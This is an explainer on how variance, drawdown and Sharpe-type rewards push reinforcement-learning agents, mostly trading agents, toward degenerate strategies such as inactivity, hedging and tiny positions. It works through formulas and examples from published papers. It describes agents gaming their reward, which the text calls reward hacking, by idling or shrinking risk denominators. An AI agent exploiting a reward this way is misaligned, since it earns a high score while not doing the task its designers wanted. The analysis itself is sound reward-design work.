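# Inactivity and other degenerate strategies under rewards for stability

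## What is a stability-weighted reward, and when is a strategy degenerate?

A stability-weighted reward is a score that rises when an agent's results vary less. Designers use such scores to train and rank trading programs, keep industrial processes within bounds, and judge whether AI agents behave predictably. These scores share a weakness, which is that the agent that does the least often has the steadiest results. For example, a trading program that makes no trades loses no money, and its account balance stays constant. A strategy is degenerate when it scores well while doing little or none of the task the designers wanted to measure.

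### Agents, rewards and episodes

Most of the vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error to improve a numerical score. *Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2024) describes the standard setup, in which an agent acts on an environment and observes what follows. The agent's policy is the rule for choosing its next action based on what it has observed so far. A reward function assigns a number to each action in each situation, and the aim is to find the policy with the highest expected sum of rewards, meaning the average over all possible random outcomes, weighted by their probability.

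Applications in finance use the same setup. *The Evolution of Reinforcement Learning in Quantitative Finance* (Pippas, Ludvig and Turkay, 2024) reviews 167 publications, in which the agent is typically a trader or portfolio manager and the environment is the market. The actions may be as simple as buy, hold and sell, or they may shift the share of money in each asset by any amount.

Learning often proceeds in episodes, which are complete runs of the task. *Constructing Ancestral Recombination Graphs through Reinforcement Learning* (2024) uses a maze as an illustration. An episode begins when the agent enters the maze and ends when it escapes, and the agent loses one point for every time step in between, so standing still lowers its total reward. By contrast, Pippas and colleagues describe a trading system by Carta and colleagues in which an idle agent receives a reward of zero.

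"Return" means the total reward from an episode in reinforcement learning, and the percentage gain over a day, month or year in finance. Both uses are too well established to avoid, but the meaning is normally clear from context.

### Measuring how much results vary

Suppose a trader's monthly returns are +3%, −1%, +3% and −1%. The mean is 1%. Each return is 2 percentage points from the mean, so the variance, the average squared distance from the mean, is 4. The standard deviation is the square root of the variance, 2 percentage points, and has the same units as the returns. People in finance call the standard deviation of returns "volatility" and usually quote it per year, multiplying a daily figure by the square root of 252, the approximate number of trading days in a year.

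Drawdown is the fall from the highest value reached so far. Chekhlov, Uryasev and Zabarankin (2003), in *Portfolio Optimization with Drawdown Constraints*, give the example of a portfolio that peaked at $10 million and is now worth $9 million, a drawdown of $1 million, or 10%. The maximum drawdown is the largest such fall over the whole period. Unlike volatility, it depends on the order of returns. If the trader above had both good months first and then both bad months, volatility would not change, but the maximum drawdown would rise from about 1% to about 2%.

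It also matters whether variation is measured across episodes or across steps. Imagine an agent that gains 10 points on the first step of every episode and loses 10 on the second. Its return variance, the variance of the total from one episode to the next, is zero because every total is zero. Its reward volatility, the variance of the single-step rewards, is 100. Penalising return variance can produce quite different behaviour from penalising reward volatility.

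### Penalties, ratios and composites

The simplest way to reward stability is to subtract a charge for variability from the mean:

score = mean − λ × variance

The factor λ is the risk-aversion weight. At λ = 0 the formula is the ordinary objective, and a larger λ penalizes variance more heavily. Panda, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Nonparametric Variance-Penalized Actor-Critic*, apply this penalty to the return variance and trace the idea to Markowitz's portfolio theory. They favor it because one interpretable number controls the trade-off between risk and return. Other designers subtract the standard deviation instead, or count only downside variation.

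The last of those options addresses a problem with variance, which treats unexpectedly good outcomes the same as unexpectedly bad ones. *Time-Inhomogeneous Volatility Aversion for Financial Applications of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes it as a well-known flaw that a mean-variance objective sometimes leads an agent to avoid an uncertain large gain. For example, if one policy always earns 1 and another earns either 1 or 11 on a coin toss, the second never earns less than the first. But the second has a mean of 6 and a variance of 25, so with λ = 0.5 it scores 6 − 0.5 × 25 = −6.5, while the first scores 1.

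Ratios divide by the risk figure where penalties subtract it. Three are in common use:

- Sharpe ratio = (mean return − risk-free rate) / standard deviation of returns
- Sortino ratio = (mean return − risk-free rate) / downside deviation
- Calmar ratio = annualised return / maximum drawdown

The risk-free rate is what the money could have earned without risk, for instance in short-term government bills. Downside deviation resembles the standard deviation but leaves out gains. *AEL* (2026), which uses all three ratios to grade software agents, computes it by replacing every positive return with zero before squaring and averaging. None of the three ratios is defined for a perfectly flat record. Maguire, Moser and colleagues, in *A Probabilistic Risk-to-Reward Measure for Evaluating the Performance of Financial Securities*, point out that a riskless investment has no variability and therefore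 an undefined Sharpe ratio, and *Portfolio Optimization under Recursive Utility via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines the Calmar ratio only where the maximum drawdown is above zero. An agent that holds no position therefore has no ratio, but one that holds a tiny position can have an enormous ratio.

A ratio describes a whole period, but a learning agent usually needs a reward at each step. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Optimal Portfolio Allocation* (2026) therefore uses the differential Sharpe ratio, which Moody and colleagues introduced in 1998. The method keeps running estimates of the average return and the average squared return, and rewards the agent according to how much the newest return raises or lowers the running Sharpe ratio.

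Composites add up several measures. Srivastava, Aryan and Singh (2025), in *Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning Reward for Financial Trading*, propose this one, with a, b, c and d as weights that the designer chooses:

score = a × annualised return − b × downside deviation + c × differential return + d × Treynor ratio

The differential return is the average margin over a benchmark, divided by the portfolio's beta, which measures how strongly the portfolio moves with the market. The Treynor ratio is the annualised return above the risk-free rate, also divided by beta. The paper argues for mixing measures on the grounds that any single metric invites reward hacking, where the agent gets a high score in a way the designer did not intend. That is plausible, but half of the terms in this composite are ratios that stay bounded only if beta stays away from zero. Srivastava and colleagues take beta's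 typical range to be 0.3 to 3, but an agent that can bet on falling prices as well as rising ones could push it much lower.

Some composite scores rank the competitors on each measure, then add each competitor's ranks instead of its values. Ranks don't record the size of the differences, so a trivial lead on one measure can cancel a huge deficit on another.

Stability-weighted rewards are common in the research literature, but they are not the most common kind. Pippas and colleagues found that most academic work on trading agents uses plain profit as the reward, with risk-adjusted measures such as the Sharpe ratio second.

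### Why designers want steady results

A deep drawdown may force a trader to sell everything at the bottom of the market and, as *On a Convex Measure of Drawdown Risk* (2014) observes, miss the recovery. A strategy with an excellent long-run average return is of little use to a trader who cannot stay invested long enough to earn it.

Other people often decide when a strategy must stop. Chekhlov and colleagues describe fund managers whose only income is client fees, so losing the accounts ends the business even if the strategy is sound. Clients decide whether to fire a manager mostly by the depth and length of the drawdown. A commodity trading adviser seldom keeps a client whose account has been below its peak for more than two years. Inside an investment bank, they report, a trader running a system would normally face a review at a drawdown of around 15% of the backing capital and a shutdown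 at around 20%. These are practitioners' rules of thumb from 2003, but they explain why someone would include drawdown directly in an objective.

Steady performance is also harder to attribute to luck. Maguire and colleagues compare two portfolios that both return 12%, one smoothly and the other erratically. An investor therefore has more reason to expect the smooth one to repeat its performance next year.

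Outside finance, a control policy that makes good product on average can still damage equipment and waste material if it occasionally drives a process into an unstable region, as Panda and colleagues argue. In their case study of superconductor manufacturing, one variance-penalised method cut the variability of the critical current (the most current the material can carry while remaining superconducting) by 74% and the standard deviation of the episode return by 63%. Manufacturers have good reason to want reductions like these, which are not degenerate.

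For AI agents that carry out tasks for a user, the concern is whether the same request produces the same behaviour each time. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) makes consistency across repeated runs under identical conditions one of four dimensions of reliability, and stresses that a more capable system is not automatically more reliable. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) also requires a consistent agent to reach the same result by a similar sequence of steps.

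### Two traders

A small invented example shows how a sensible wish for stability can go wrong. Trader A earns 6% a year with 20% volatility. Trader B earns 0.01% with 0.002% volatility. Set the risk-free rate to zero and compare them, each with $1 million to invest:

| | Trader A | Trader B |
|---|---|---|
| Annual return | 6% | 0.01% |
| Volatility | 20% | 0.002% |
| Sharpe ratio | 0.3 | 5 |
| Average gain on $1 million | $60,000 | $100 |

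B made only a hundred dollars, a lower return than A's, but B's returns are less volatile and its Sharpe ratio is more than sixteen times A's. B also comes out ahead on a composite that adds the traders' ranks on return, volatility and Sharpe ratio, with 4 points to A's 5 (lower is better).

Under a variance penalty, by contrast, the winner depends on λ. With returns written as fractions, trader A scores 0.06 − 0.04λ and trader B scores almost exactly 0.0001 at any moderate λ. A therefore wins at λ = 1, where it scores 0.02, but loses to B at λ = 2, where it scores −0.02.

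This result depends partly on the risk-free rate being set to zero. That is a common convention; *FinSMART* (2026), which tests a trading system built on news sentiment, adopts it because yields were persistently low during the years it studied. At a risk-free rate of 4%, A's Sharpe ratio falls to 0.1 and B's to −1,995. But if B keeps the million dollars in government bills that pay 4%, and earns the 0.01% on top, its ratio is 5 again. A designer who wants the risk-free rate to expose an idle trader therefore has to check whether the accounts credit interest on idle cash.

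### Three ways to be degenerate

Exposure, written w, is the size of the position or commitment an agent takes. The simplest degenerate strategy is inactivity, where the agent chooses w = 0 in nearly every situation. For example, a trader stays in cash, a robot stays where it is, or a language model declines to attempt the question. If doing nothing earns nothing, inactivity scores zero under a variance penalty, which beats every strategy whose penalty exceeds its mean return.

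A fully hedged agent can look active even though it has no net exposure. A hedge is a position that gains when another position loses. For example, a trader may own $1 million of a fund and also have sold $1 million of the same fund short, which is a bet that its price will fall. The trader may have many transactions and large holdings on both sides, but the gains on one side cancel the losses on the other, so the net return is close to zero before fees. Counting trades will therefore not reveal this strategy.

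Trader B uses the remaining form, shrinking the denominator. The agent keeps very little exposure, so its measured risk is tiny and the ratio is inflated. Volatility has to fall by a larger proportion than return, because halving a position halves both and leaves the ratio unchanged. B's return is 1/600 of A's, but B's volatility is 1/10,000 of A's. Sometimes the ratio can rise without any change in trading. Maguire and colleagues note that the Sharpe ratio depends on whether one calculates returns daily, weekly or monthly, and that this choice opens the measure to manipulation.

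Many ways of gaming a score do not take these forms. *Sharpening Sharpe Ratios* derives strategies that use options, contracts whose payoff depends on the price of another asset, to reach the highest possible expected Sharpe ratio. A manager who follows them may mislead investors but is not idle. Whether a strategy is degenerate also depends on what the measure is for. B's record would be unremarkable in an account meant only to keep cash safe, and it is degenerate only if someone hired B to invest.

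For the same reason, idleness alone does not prove a fault. Suppose a trader cannot predict prices and pays 0.1% on each trade. Each trade loses 0.1% on average, so the best policy is not to trade, even if the reward counts only profit. To call an idle agent broken, we need to know whether it could have gained by acting. An agent may also be idle because its training went wrong. Panda and colleagues warn that in noisy environments a poor estimate of the variance can make the learner overly conservative, in which case the inactivity comes from the estimate rather than the objective.

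Stability-weighted rewards do not always produce idleness. *AllocFlow* (2026) compared several rewards for training a system to trade a portfolio from raw market data, using the same data for each. The policy trained on the Sharpe ratio had the smallest maximum drawdown and the highest Calmar ratio, and it traded more than the policies trained on plain returns. Trading less therefore cannot fully explain its smaller losses, although turnover is an imperfect guide to exposure. Another policy, trained on a reward labelled "risk-adjusted return", lost 10.63% with a maximum drawdown of 28.6%.

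## When does a penalty on variance or drawdown make inaction the best policy?

At λ = 2, trader A scored lower than the nearly idle trader B because A had to invest everything or nothing. With only three-eighths of the money in the market, A would have scored about 0.011, far more than B's 0.0001. Under a variance penalty, an agent that can choose its position size can usually do better by reducing its position than by stopping. Inaction becomes the best policy when something rules out small positions, such as a fixed cost, a different risk measure or a task that cannot be done in part.

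### Positions of any size

Suppose each unit of exposure has a mean gain of μ and a standard deviation of σ. An agent with exposure w has a mean gain of wμ and a variance of w²σ², so the variance penalty gives

score = wμ − λw²σ²

The slope of this curve is μ − 2λwσ². Setting the slope to zero gives the best exposure:

w* = μ / (2λσ²)

With μ = 0.05 and σ = 0.20, the best exposure is 0.625 at λ = 1, 0.0625 at λ = 10 and 0.00625 at λ = 100. It shrinks as λ grows but never reaches zero, because halving a position halves the gain and quarters the penalty. If the mean gain is positive, a small enough position is therefore better than doing nothing.

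A fixed cost changes this. Putting w* back into the formula gives a best possible score of μ²/(4λσ²). If acting at all costs k, perhaps for a data subscription, the agent should act only if that score exceeds k. Inaction therefore wins when

λ > μ² / (4σ²k)

With k = 0.005, the threshold is λ = 3.125. A tiny increase in λ past this point cuts the best exposure from 0.2, a fifth of the agent's money, to zero.

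Costs that grow with the size of the trade do not have this effect. A proportional fee reduces μ, so for any λ the agent should stop trading only if the fee consumes the whole expected gain. *Realistic Market Impact Modeling for Reinforcement Learning Trading Environments* (Abbade and Costa, 2026) simulates a proportional cost of 0.05% plus price-impact costs that grow with the square of the order size, so small trades stay cheap.

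A minimum position has an effect similar to a fixed cost. If the smallest allowed exposure is m, inaction is the best policy when λ exceeds μ/(mσ²). For trader A, with m = 1, this threshold is 0.06/0.04 = 1.5.

The result also changes if the designer penalises the standard deviation instead of the variance:

score = wμ − λwσ = w(μ − λσ)

This is linear in w, so the agent should take the largest position allowed if λ is below μ/σ and no position if λ is above it. In the example the switch comes at λ = 0.25. No value of λ makes a moderate position the best one, so a designer who wants a cautious trader will get one that either takes the largest position or doesn't trade. The threshold μ/σ is the Sharpe ratio with a risk-free rate of zero, so under this penalty the agent should ignore every opportunity whose Sharpe ratio is below λ.

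### Tasks that pay all or nothing

Many tasks have no adjustable exposure. A robot either reaches the exit or does not. Suppose an attempt succeeds with probability p and pays R, while failure pays nothing. The mean is pR and the variance is p(1 − p)R², so

score = pR − λp(1 − p)R² = pR × [1 − λ(1 − p)R]

Not trying scores zero. Inaction is therefore the best policy when λ(1 − p)R is greater than 1.

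An agent that succeeds nine times in ten should stop trying when λ is above 10 if success earns 1 point, and doubling the reward to 2 points halves that threshold to 5. If a designer chooses λ = 1 with a reward of 1 point and a colleague later rescales the reward to 100, an agent with a 98% success rate should no longer attempt the same task, because 1 × 0.02 × 100 = 2, which is greater than 1.

If λR = 5, attempting the task scores higher than inaction under this formula only when p is above 0.8, and the score for attempting it falls as p rises from 0 to 0.4. An unskilled agent's score would therefore fall as it began to improve, so training could leave it idle even where a skilled agent should act.

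Any variance penalty is sensitive to the scale of the rewards. Luo, Liu and colleagues (2023) point out in *An Alternative to Variance* that multiplying every reward by c multiplies the mean by c but the variance by c², which can change the optimal policy. To keep the same policy, the designer has to divide the penalty weight λ by c.

A maze experiment by Luo and colleagues shows that a tuned setting can fail when the size of the reward changes. The agent could take a risky route or a slightly longer safe one, and the researchers raised the reward for reaching the goal from 20 to 40. All the methods that penalised return variance did worse. A method that penalised reward volatility had found the safe route at 20 but failed at 40. For the methods based on return variance, the problem was in training, because the larger reward was certain on the safe route and so added nothing to that route's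 variance. Luo and colleagues attribute the problem to the way these methods estimate variance, since squaring the returns makes learning sensitive to their size.

"An Alternative to Variance: Gini Deviation for Risk-averse Policy Gradient" proposes replacing the variance with the Gini deviation, which is half the average absolute difference between two independent outcomes. The Gini deviation scales in proportion to the reward, so changing the reward's units no longer changes the best policy. But like the standard deviation, it also grows in proportion to exposure, so when the agent can adjust its position, the best choice again switches abruptly from the largest position allowed to none as the penalty weight λ rises. If returns are normally distributed with mean μ = 0.05 and standard deviation σ = 0.20, the switch happens at a λ of about 0.44.

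The right value of λ also depends on how the algorithm estimates variance. Panda and colleagues tuned λ separately for each method because the estimates differed in units and scale. They considered only values that lowered the mean return by at most 5%, which would exclude most idle policies. In their superconductor study, λ = 1 led the agent towards nearly constant control actions, and they describe the penalty as dominating the performance signal.

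The results suggest that the nearly constant policy, trained at λ = 1, was not the best response to a variance penalty. It had a mean return of 58.04 and a standard deviation of 4.16, against 57.03 and 2.52 for the policy trained at λ = 0.1. If we score both by mean return minus actual return variance (λ = 1), the nearly constant policy gets 40.7 and the other gets 50.7. The algorithm penalised an estimate of the variance, and at the high weight it produced a policy that was both overcautious and less steady.

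*Variance-Averse n-Step Offline Reinforcement Learning for Sparse Long-Horizon Environments* (2026) found a similar dependence on the task in simulated robots that learn from recorded data. On one maze, success was 93.6% at an aversion setting of 2, about 65% at 4 and zero at 5. Results at 4 varied greatly between training runs. On another maze, with a humanoid robot, success stayed between 78% and 87% at settings from 0 to 10. Raising the setting shifts the learner's focus from average outcomes towards worst cases. It is not a weight on variance, so the thresholds above do not apply exactly. The paper calls the failed policies overly conservative, which does not necessarily mean that the robots stood still.

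### Charging for drawdown

A designer can penalise drawdown in two ways. A level penalty applies at every step while the account is below its peak, and an increase penalty applies only when the drawdown gets deeper.

For example, suppose an account loses 10% on the first of 50 days. The level charge is 0.05 times the current drawdown each day, and the increase charge is 0.05 times any new drawdown. The totals over the 50 days are:

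| What the agent does | Level charge | Increase charge |
|---|---|---|
| Holds cash throughout | 0 | 0 |
| Loses 10%, then moves to cash | 0.25 | 0.005 |
| Loses 10%, then recovers evenly, reaching its old peak on day 51 | 0.1275 | 0.005 |

An agent that moves to cash before a loss avoids both the penalty on the level of drawdown and the penalty on increases in drawdown. If it moves to cash after the loss, the account stays below its peak, so the level penalty continues until the episode ends. Only a recovery can stop it sooner. Under the increase penalty, the agent has already been penalized for the loss, and holding cash adds no further penalty. It should return to the market only if the expected gain is larger than the expected penalty for future losses.

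### A level charge in practice

Yerra and Allam (2026), in *Semantic State Abstraction Interfaces for LLM-Augmented Portfolio Decisions*, train an agent to trade 30 large technology-heavy US stocks, using prices and scores that a language model assigns to news. The printed reward for each day is

reward = 0.0001 × (change in portfolio value / initial value) − 0.1 × drawdown²

A gain of 1% of the initial capital adds 0.000001 to the reward, while a 1% drawdown subtracts 0.00001 per day, ten times as much. At a 10% drawdown, the penalty for a single day cancels the reward for a 1,000% gain. An agent that optimized this reward well would almost certainly stay in cash from the start.

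The paper's appendix describes the charge as mild for small losses, which is hard to square with these figures. It also argues that deeper drawdowns create stronger pressure to reduce exposure. A short calculation points the other way for an agent that is already below its peak. If the drawdown is d, the next drawdown is roughly d minus w times the return, and its expected square is

(d − wμ)² + w²σ²

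The charge is smallest at an exposure of w = dμ/(μ² + σ²), where d is the current drawdown and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the gain. With μ = 0.05 and σ = 0.20, this exposure is zero at the peak, about 0.12 at a drawdown of 10% and about 0.47 at 40%. The charge therefore discourages an agent at its peak from entering the market but, if the mean gain is positive, encourages it to take more risk as its drawdown grows.

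The trained agent did not stay in cash. From 2019 to 2023 it returned 190% with a maximum drawdown of 42.5%, while holding all 30 stocks in equal amounts returned 244% with a maximum drawdown of 36.7%. In 2022 the agent lost 38.9%, against 29.0% for the equal holding, so it was very unlikely to have been mostly in cash. The penalty for one day at its deepest drawdown would have been nearly a hundred times the reward for all five years of profit.

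So either training failed to find a very simple and much better policy, or the agent learned from a reward that differs from the printed one. A difference in units could explain such a mismatch. If the factor of 0.0001 multiplied dollars in a $1 million account, a 1% gain would earn 1 point and the drawdown penalty would hardly matter. That is only a guess. Until someone settles which explanation is right, we cannot learn much about level penalties from this agent's behaviour.

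### Charges on new drawdown

A penalty on increases in drawdown is effectively a penalty on losses. Each loss deepens the drawdown by the amount lost divided by the account's peak value, and gains never deepen it. The agent therefore incurs a penalty on every losing day, even one that follows a partial recovery and leaves the account above its earlier low.

If the penalty is proportional to the increase in drawdown, it behaves like a penalty on the standard deviation. With a penalty rate c and an average daily loss L per unit of exposure, counting winning days as zero, the expected score is roughly w(μ − cL), where μ is now measured per day. The agent should therefore be inactive when c exceeds μ/L. This threshold depends on how often the penalty is applied. For an asset with a mean return of 5% a year and 20% volatility, it is about 0.04 with a daily penalty and about 0.87 with a yearly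 one, because winning days largely offset losing days over a year.

Abbade and Costa square the increase and subtract it from the differential Sharpe ratio. The penalty for a 4% fall is then sixteen times the penalty for a 1% fall, and the penalty on a very small position almost disappears, as it does with variance. They also multiply both terms by the same scaling factor, so changing it does not alter the balance between them. In Yerra and Allam's printed formula, the scaling factor applies only to profit.

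A drawdown penalty would be much weaker if the agent were also rewarded equally for reducing drawdown. Increases and decreases would then cancel over the episode, leaving a penalty only for the drawdown at the end. Ng and colleagues showed in 1999 that reward terms which cancel in a particular way leave the optimal policy unchanged, but this guarantee does not cover a penalty that ignores recoveries. *Decomposable Reward Modeling and Realistic Environment Design for Reinforcement Learning-Based Forex Trading* (2026) cites that work as a reason to keep profit as the main signal in its currency-trading reward and to introduce the other penalties gradually.

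Duong and Huynh (2026), in *PPO-HRAP*, combine a proportional increase charge with several other terms. Their agent divides its money between cash and a fund that tracks the S&P 500 index of large US companies, and it can also bet against the fund. Its daily reward is

reward = log return − c × (increase in drawdown) − 0.02 × (w − target)² − 0.0015 × |change in w|

A fixed rule sets the target exposure from recent price trends and the VIX, an index of expected market volatility. The charge rate c also depends on the VIX. The rate is 0.05 when the VIX is at its average for the past year, zero when it is two standard deviations below that average, and 0.125 when it is three or more standard deviations above.

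Duong and Huynh explain that the return term is meant to prevent "a purely defensive cash strategy". Whether it does depends on the asset. For the example asset above, a charge rate of 0.05 exceeds the threshold of 0.04, so the return term alone would not keep the agent invested.

Other parts of the design do much more to prevent inactivity. In a calm rising market the target is 1, so an agent holding only cash loses 0.02 a day, about a hundred times the example asset's average daily gain. The system also blends the agent's choice with the target, giving the target 60% of the weight. The agent's lowest possible choice is −1, so the actual exposure in such a market is at least 0.4 × (−1) + 0.6 × 1 = 0.2, which rules out complete inactivity whatever the agent learns.

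The paper also tests simpler agents without the target or the blending. One was rewarded with its log return minus a level charge on drawdown. In the main test, from 2020 to 2022, it gained 5.9% with a maximum drawdown of 9.5%, while holding the index fund gained 17.6% with a maximum drawdown of 34.1%. That looks like a partial retreat into cash. But across five runs with different random seeds, including the seed from the main test, the paper reports an average maximum drawdown of 35.5% with a standard deviation of 3.2 percentage points. Five numbers with that average and spread cannot include 9.5%, so at least one of the two results must be wrong or come from a different setup. On two other index funds, the agent with the level charge bought and held.

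An agent with a variance penalty also kept trading. On a fund tracking the Nasdaq-100 index, it turned over its portfolio about 35 times in three years and lost 17.7%, while buying and holding the same fund gained 23.1%.

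## Why do return-to-risk ratios favour very small positions?

Under a variance penalty, an asset with a positive mean gain has a best position size for every λ. Under the Sharpe ratio it has none. If μ is the mean gain above the risk-free rate for each unit of exposure, and σ is the standard deviation, then at exposure w

Sharpe ratio = wμ / (wσ) = μ/σ

For the example asset, with μ = 0.05 and σ = 0.20, the ratio is 0.25 whether the agent invests ten dollars or a million. Because the ratio does not depend on position size, it gives the agent no reason to invest a useful amount, and even a slight preference for low risk elsewhere in the reward can push exposure towards zero.

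Return-to-risk ratios are also insensitive to scale outside finance. Nägele, Olle and colleagues (2024), in *Tackling Decision Processes with Non-Cumulative Objectives Using Reinforcement Learning*, suggest the Sharpe ratio for managing chronic disease, where stable health is better than sporadic improvement. A treatment with a tenth of another's benefit and a tenth of its variation would get the same score.

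### What breaks the tie

Suppose a designer subtracts c times the volatility from the ratio:

score = μ/σ − cwσ

Reducing w now always raises the score, however small c is. There is no best exposure, because the score keeps rising as w approaches zero and the ratio is undefined at w = 0. Abbade and Costa's reward, the differential Sharpe ratio minus a penalty on new drawdown, also favours smaller positions, as do their price-impact costs. If the cost of trading is kw², the ratio becomes (μ − kw)/σ, which rises as w shrinks.

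A fixed cost k has the opposite effect. It changes the ratio to μ/σ − k/(wσ), which rises with the position size w, so an agent that trades at all should take the largest position it can. Under a variance penalty, the same cost could make inaction the best policy.

Exposure cancels out of the ratio only if the agent scales all its positions by the same factor. Changing exposure during the period can raise the ratio. Suppose an agent gains g on the first day of a 252-day trading year, then holds cash that earns nothing. Its mean daily return is g/252 and its standard deviation is g√251/252, so its annualised Sharpe ratio is about 1.0 for any positive g. That is four times the ratio from holding the example asset all year.

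The agent cannot know in advance whether the first day will bring a gain, but it can decide afterwards whether to stay invested. If it stops after a gain and stays invested after a loss, its expected ratio for the year is about 0.6, assuming normally distributed returns. About half the time, it is idle for almost the whole year. An agent whose reward is the ratio achieved in each episode therefore has a reason to stop investing after an early gain.

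### Interest that the ratio does not subtract

The pressure towards small positions is much stronger if idle cash earns interest r and the designer forgets to subtract it. The ratio is then

(r + wμ) / (wσ) = μ/σ + r/(wσ)

The last term grows without limit as w shrinks. With r = 1%, the example asset gives:

| Exposure w | Ratio without subtracting interest | Ratio after subtracting interest |
|---|---|---|
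| 1 | 0.30 | 0.25 |
| 0.1 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| 0.01 | 5.25 | 0.25 |

A very small position can give a high ratio even in a bad asset. If the asset returns 5% less than cash, an exposure of 0.01 still gives a ratio of 4.75, because the interest on the other 99% of the account outweighs the loss. An agent with this position would rank far above one that invested everything in the good asset.

Subtracting interest that the account does not pay makes the ratio favour large positions instead. The ratio for the good asset becomes 0.30 − 0.05/w, which is 0.25 at full exposure and −0.20 at a tenth of it, so the agent should take the largest position allowed.

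### Dividing by losses

Downside deviation and maximum drawdown also shrink roughly in proportion to exposure, so the Sortino and Calmar ratios have the same fault. Unsubtracted interest affects them even more because it can cancel small losses completely. Interest of 1% a year is about 0.004% a day. If an asset never falls more than 3% in a day, an exposure of 0.001 limits the daily loss to 0.003%, so the account rises every day and both ratios have a denominator of zero. A slightly larger position has a few tiny losses and therefore a very large ratio.

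Short records can make these ratios undefined or very large, even without interest. Suppose an agent gains 0.1% a day for ten days. Its downside deviation and maximum drawdown are both zero, so its Sortino and Calmar ratios are undefined. If it then loses 0.01% on the eleventh day, its annualised ratios are about 45 (Sharpe), 470 (Sortino) and 2,300 (Calmar, without compounding). The Sortino and Calmar ratios are now defined, but their size depends on that one small loss.

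### Zero divided by zero

If a trader never trades and its account pays no interest, its Sharpe ratio is 0/0. A program that ranks traders or trains an agent still has to handle this undefined value.

If the program gives inactivity a score of zero, doing nothing beats every losing strategy. In a competition where most entrants lose money, an entrant that does nothing finishes in the top half. In training, an unskilled agent that pays fees will usually have a negative ratio, so it can improve its score by trading less until it stops. After that, it gets no information about which trades would have made money.

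A program could instead report a missing value or disqualify the record. Either choice handles an exactly flat record, but not one that varies very slightly. Near-zero volatility put one entry among the leaders of a public trading contest, for example.

Adding a tiny constant to the denominator prevents division by zero, but idleness still scores zero. The problem is worse if the account pays interest that the designer has not subtracted from the return. With a constant of 0.00000001 and daily interest of 0.004%, a trader that only holds cash has a daily ratio of 4,000. The constant puts a floor under the risk measure, but the floor is too low to discourage small positions.

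### The differential Sharpe ratio

Moody and Saffell (1998), in *Reinforcement Learning for Trading*, proposed the differential Sharpe ratio for online learning, where the agent updates its policy as new data arrive. Later work usually also cites their 2001 paper, *Learning to trade via direct reinforcement*. Steinmeister (2019) compared the differential ratio with plain returns and with a version based on downside deviation.

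Let A be the running average of returns and B the running average of squared returns. When a new return R arrives, both move a fraction h of the way towards it:

new A = A + h(R − A)
new B = B + h(R² − B)

The running variance is B − A², so the running Sharpe ratio is A/√(B − A²). Differentiating the updated ratio with respect to h, and setting h to zero, gives the reward for the new return:

D = [B(R − A) − ½A(R² − B)] / (B − A²)^(3/2)

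The denominator is the cube of the running volatility, so if volatility falls to a tenth of its earlier value, the denominator falls to a thousandth. The denominator is zero and the reward is undefined if recent returns are identical, or on the first step if A and B both start at zero.

The formula is easier to interpret in other units. Let s be the running Sharpe ratio, and let z be the number of running standard deviations by which the new return exceeds the average. Then

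D = z − ½s(z² − 1)

For example, suppose the running average is 0.02% a day and the running volatility is 1%, so s = 0.02. A 1% loss gives a reward of about −1. Now suppose the agent first holds cash for 500 days, with h = 0.01. The running volatility decays to about 0.08%, so the same loss gives a reward of about −12 and has about twelve times the effect on training, even though the market is no more dangerous than before.

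### Unstable rewards and cautious policies

These spikes are a numerical problem. They can occur after any quiet spell, including one the agent did not cause, and can make training erratic in either direction. By contrast, a policy that has learned to seek low variance chooses small positions consistently, even when the calculation is stable.

To tell a learned preference for tiny positions from an unstable reward calculation, a researcher can stop training, run the fixed policy on new data and record its exposure. Exposure that stays tiny across many market conditions suggests a learned preference. If rewards spike while exposure stays normal, the calculation is the more likely cause. Retraining with different starting values for A and B, or with a limit on the reward at each step, would show whether the tiny positions depend on the instability.

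The two problems can also be connected. Suppose an agent changes its usual exposure by a factor m for one step, and its opportunities are as good as its running record. The expected reward is

−½s(1 + s²)(m − 1)²

When s is positive, the best immediate choice is m = 1, which keeps exposure at its recent level. With s = 0.02, cutting exposure to a hundredth of that level lowers the reward by about 0.01, while returning to full size in one step lowers it by about 98. An agent that looks only one step ahead therefore loses little reward by shrinking its positions but a lot by restoring them quickly. Increasing exposure by 10% lowers the reward by only 0.0001, so the reward slows a return to normal size but doesn't prevent it.

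When the running ratio is negative, the sign reverses, and even stopping completely earns a small positive reward. An agent with a losing record therefore has an immediate incentive to stop.

### Optimising the exact ratio

Some recent methods avoid this approximation by optimising the Sharpe ratio itself. Ma, Liu and Xia (2025), in *Sharpe Ratio Optimization in Markov Decision Processes*, do so for problems with a finite number of situations and actions. They measure risk by the variance of single-step rewards, and they use Dinkelbach's transform, which replaces a ratio with a series of penalties. In its simplest form, the method works like this:

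1. Choose a penalty weight κ.
2. Find the policy with the highest mean − κ × standard deviation.
3. Set κ to that policy's Sharpe ratio, and repeat until κ stops changing.

Suppose fund X has a mean gain of 5% and a standard deviation of 20%, while fund Y has 2% and 4%. At κ = 0, the method chooses X, which has the higher mean. X's ratio is 0.25. At κ = 0.25, X scores zero and Y scores 0.01, so the method switches to Y. Y's ratio is 0.5. At κ = 0.5, Y scores zero and X scores −0.05, so the search ends with Y.

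But an idle policy also scores zero at that point, so it ties with the best fund. The same tie occurs with the squared ratio, which Ma and colleagues use. To break it, they assign a large variance, M, to every policy whose true variance is zero, which rules out the idle policy. They also subtract the highest reward that any riskless policy can earn, which removes the problem of uncredited interest. The rule for M does not apply to a policy with a tiny but positive variance, which keeps its ordinary ratio. Once the riskless reward is subtracted, the size of such a policy's positions does not affect that ratio.

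Squaring the ratio can also give a high score to a very steady loss. For example, an agent that buys and sells repeatedly might lose 0.01% a day in fees with a standard deviation of 0.001%, which gives a ratio of −10 and a squared ratio of 100. Ma and colleagues exclude this case by assuming that the best Sharpe ratio is larger than the absolute value of any negative one. That assumption could easily fail in a market where an agent pays fees on each trade and can trade without limit.

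Nägele and colleagues instead reward the agent at each step with the change in the Sharpe ratio of the episode so far. These changes add up to the final ratio, so maximising their expected sum maximises the expected final ratio. The agent also observes its running mean, its running mean square and the number of steps. If it can hold cash, it therefore has the incentive and the information to stop after an early gain.

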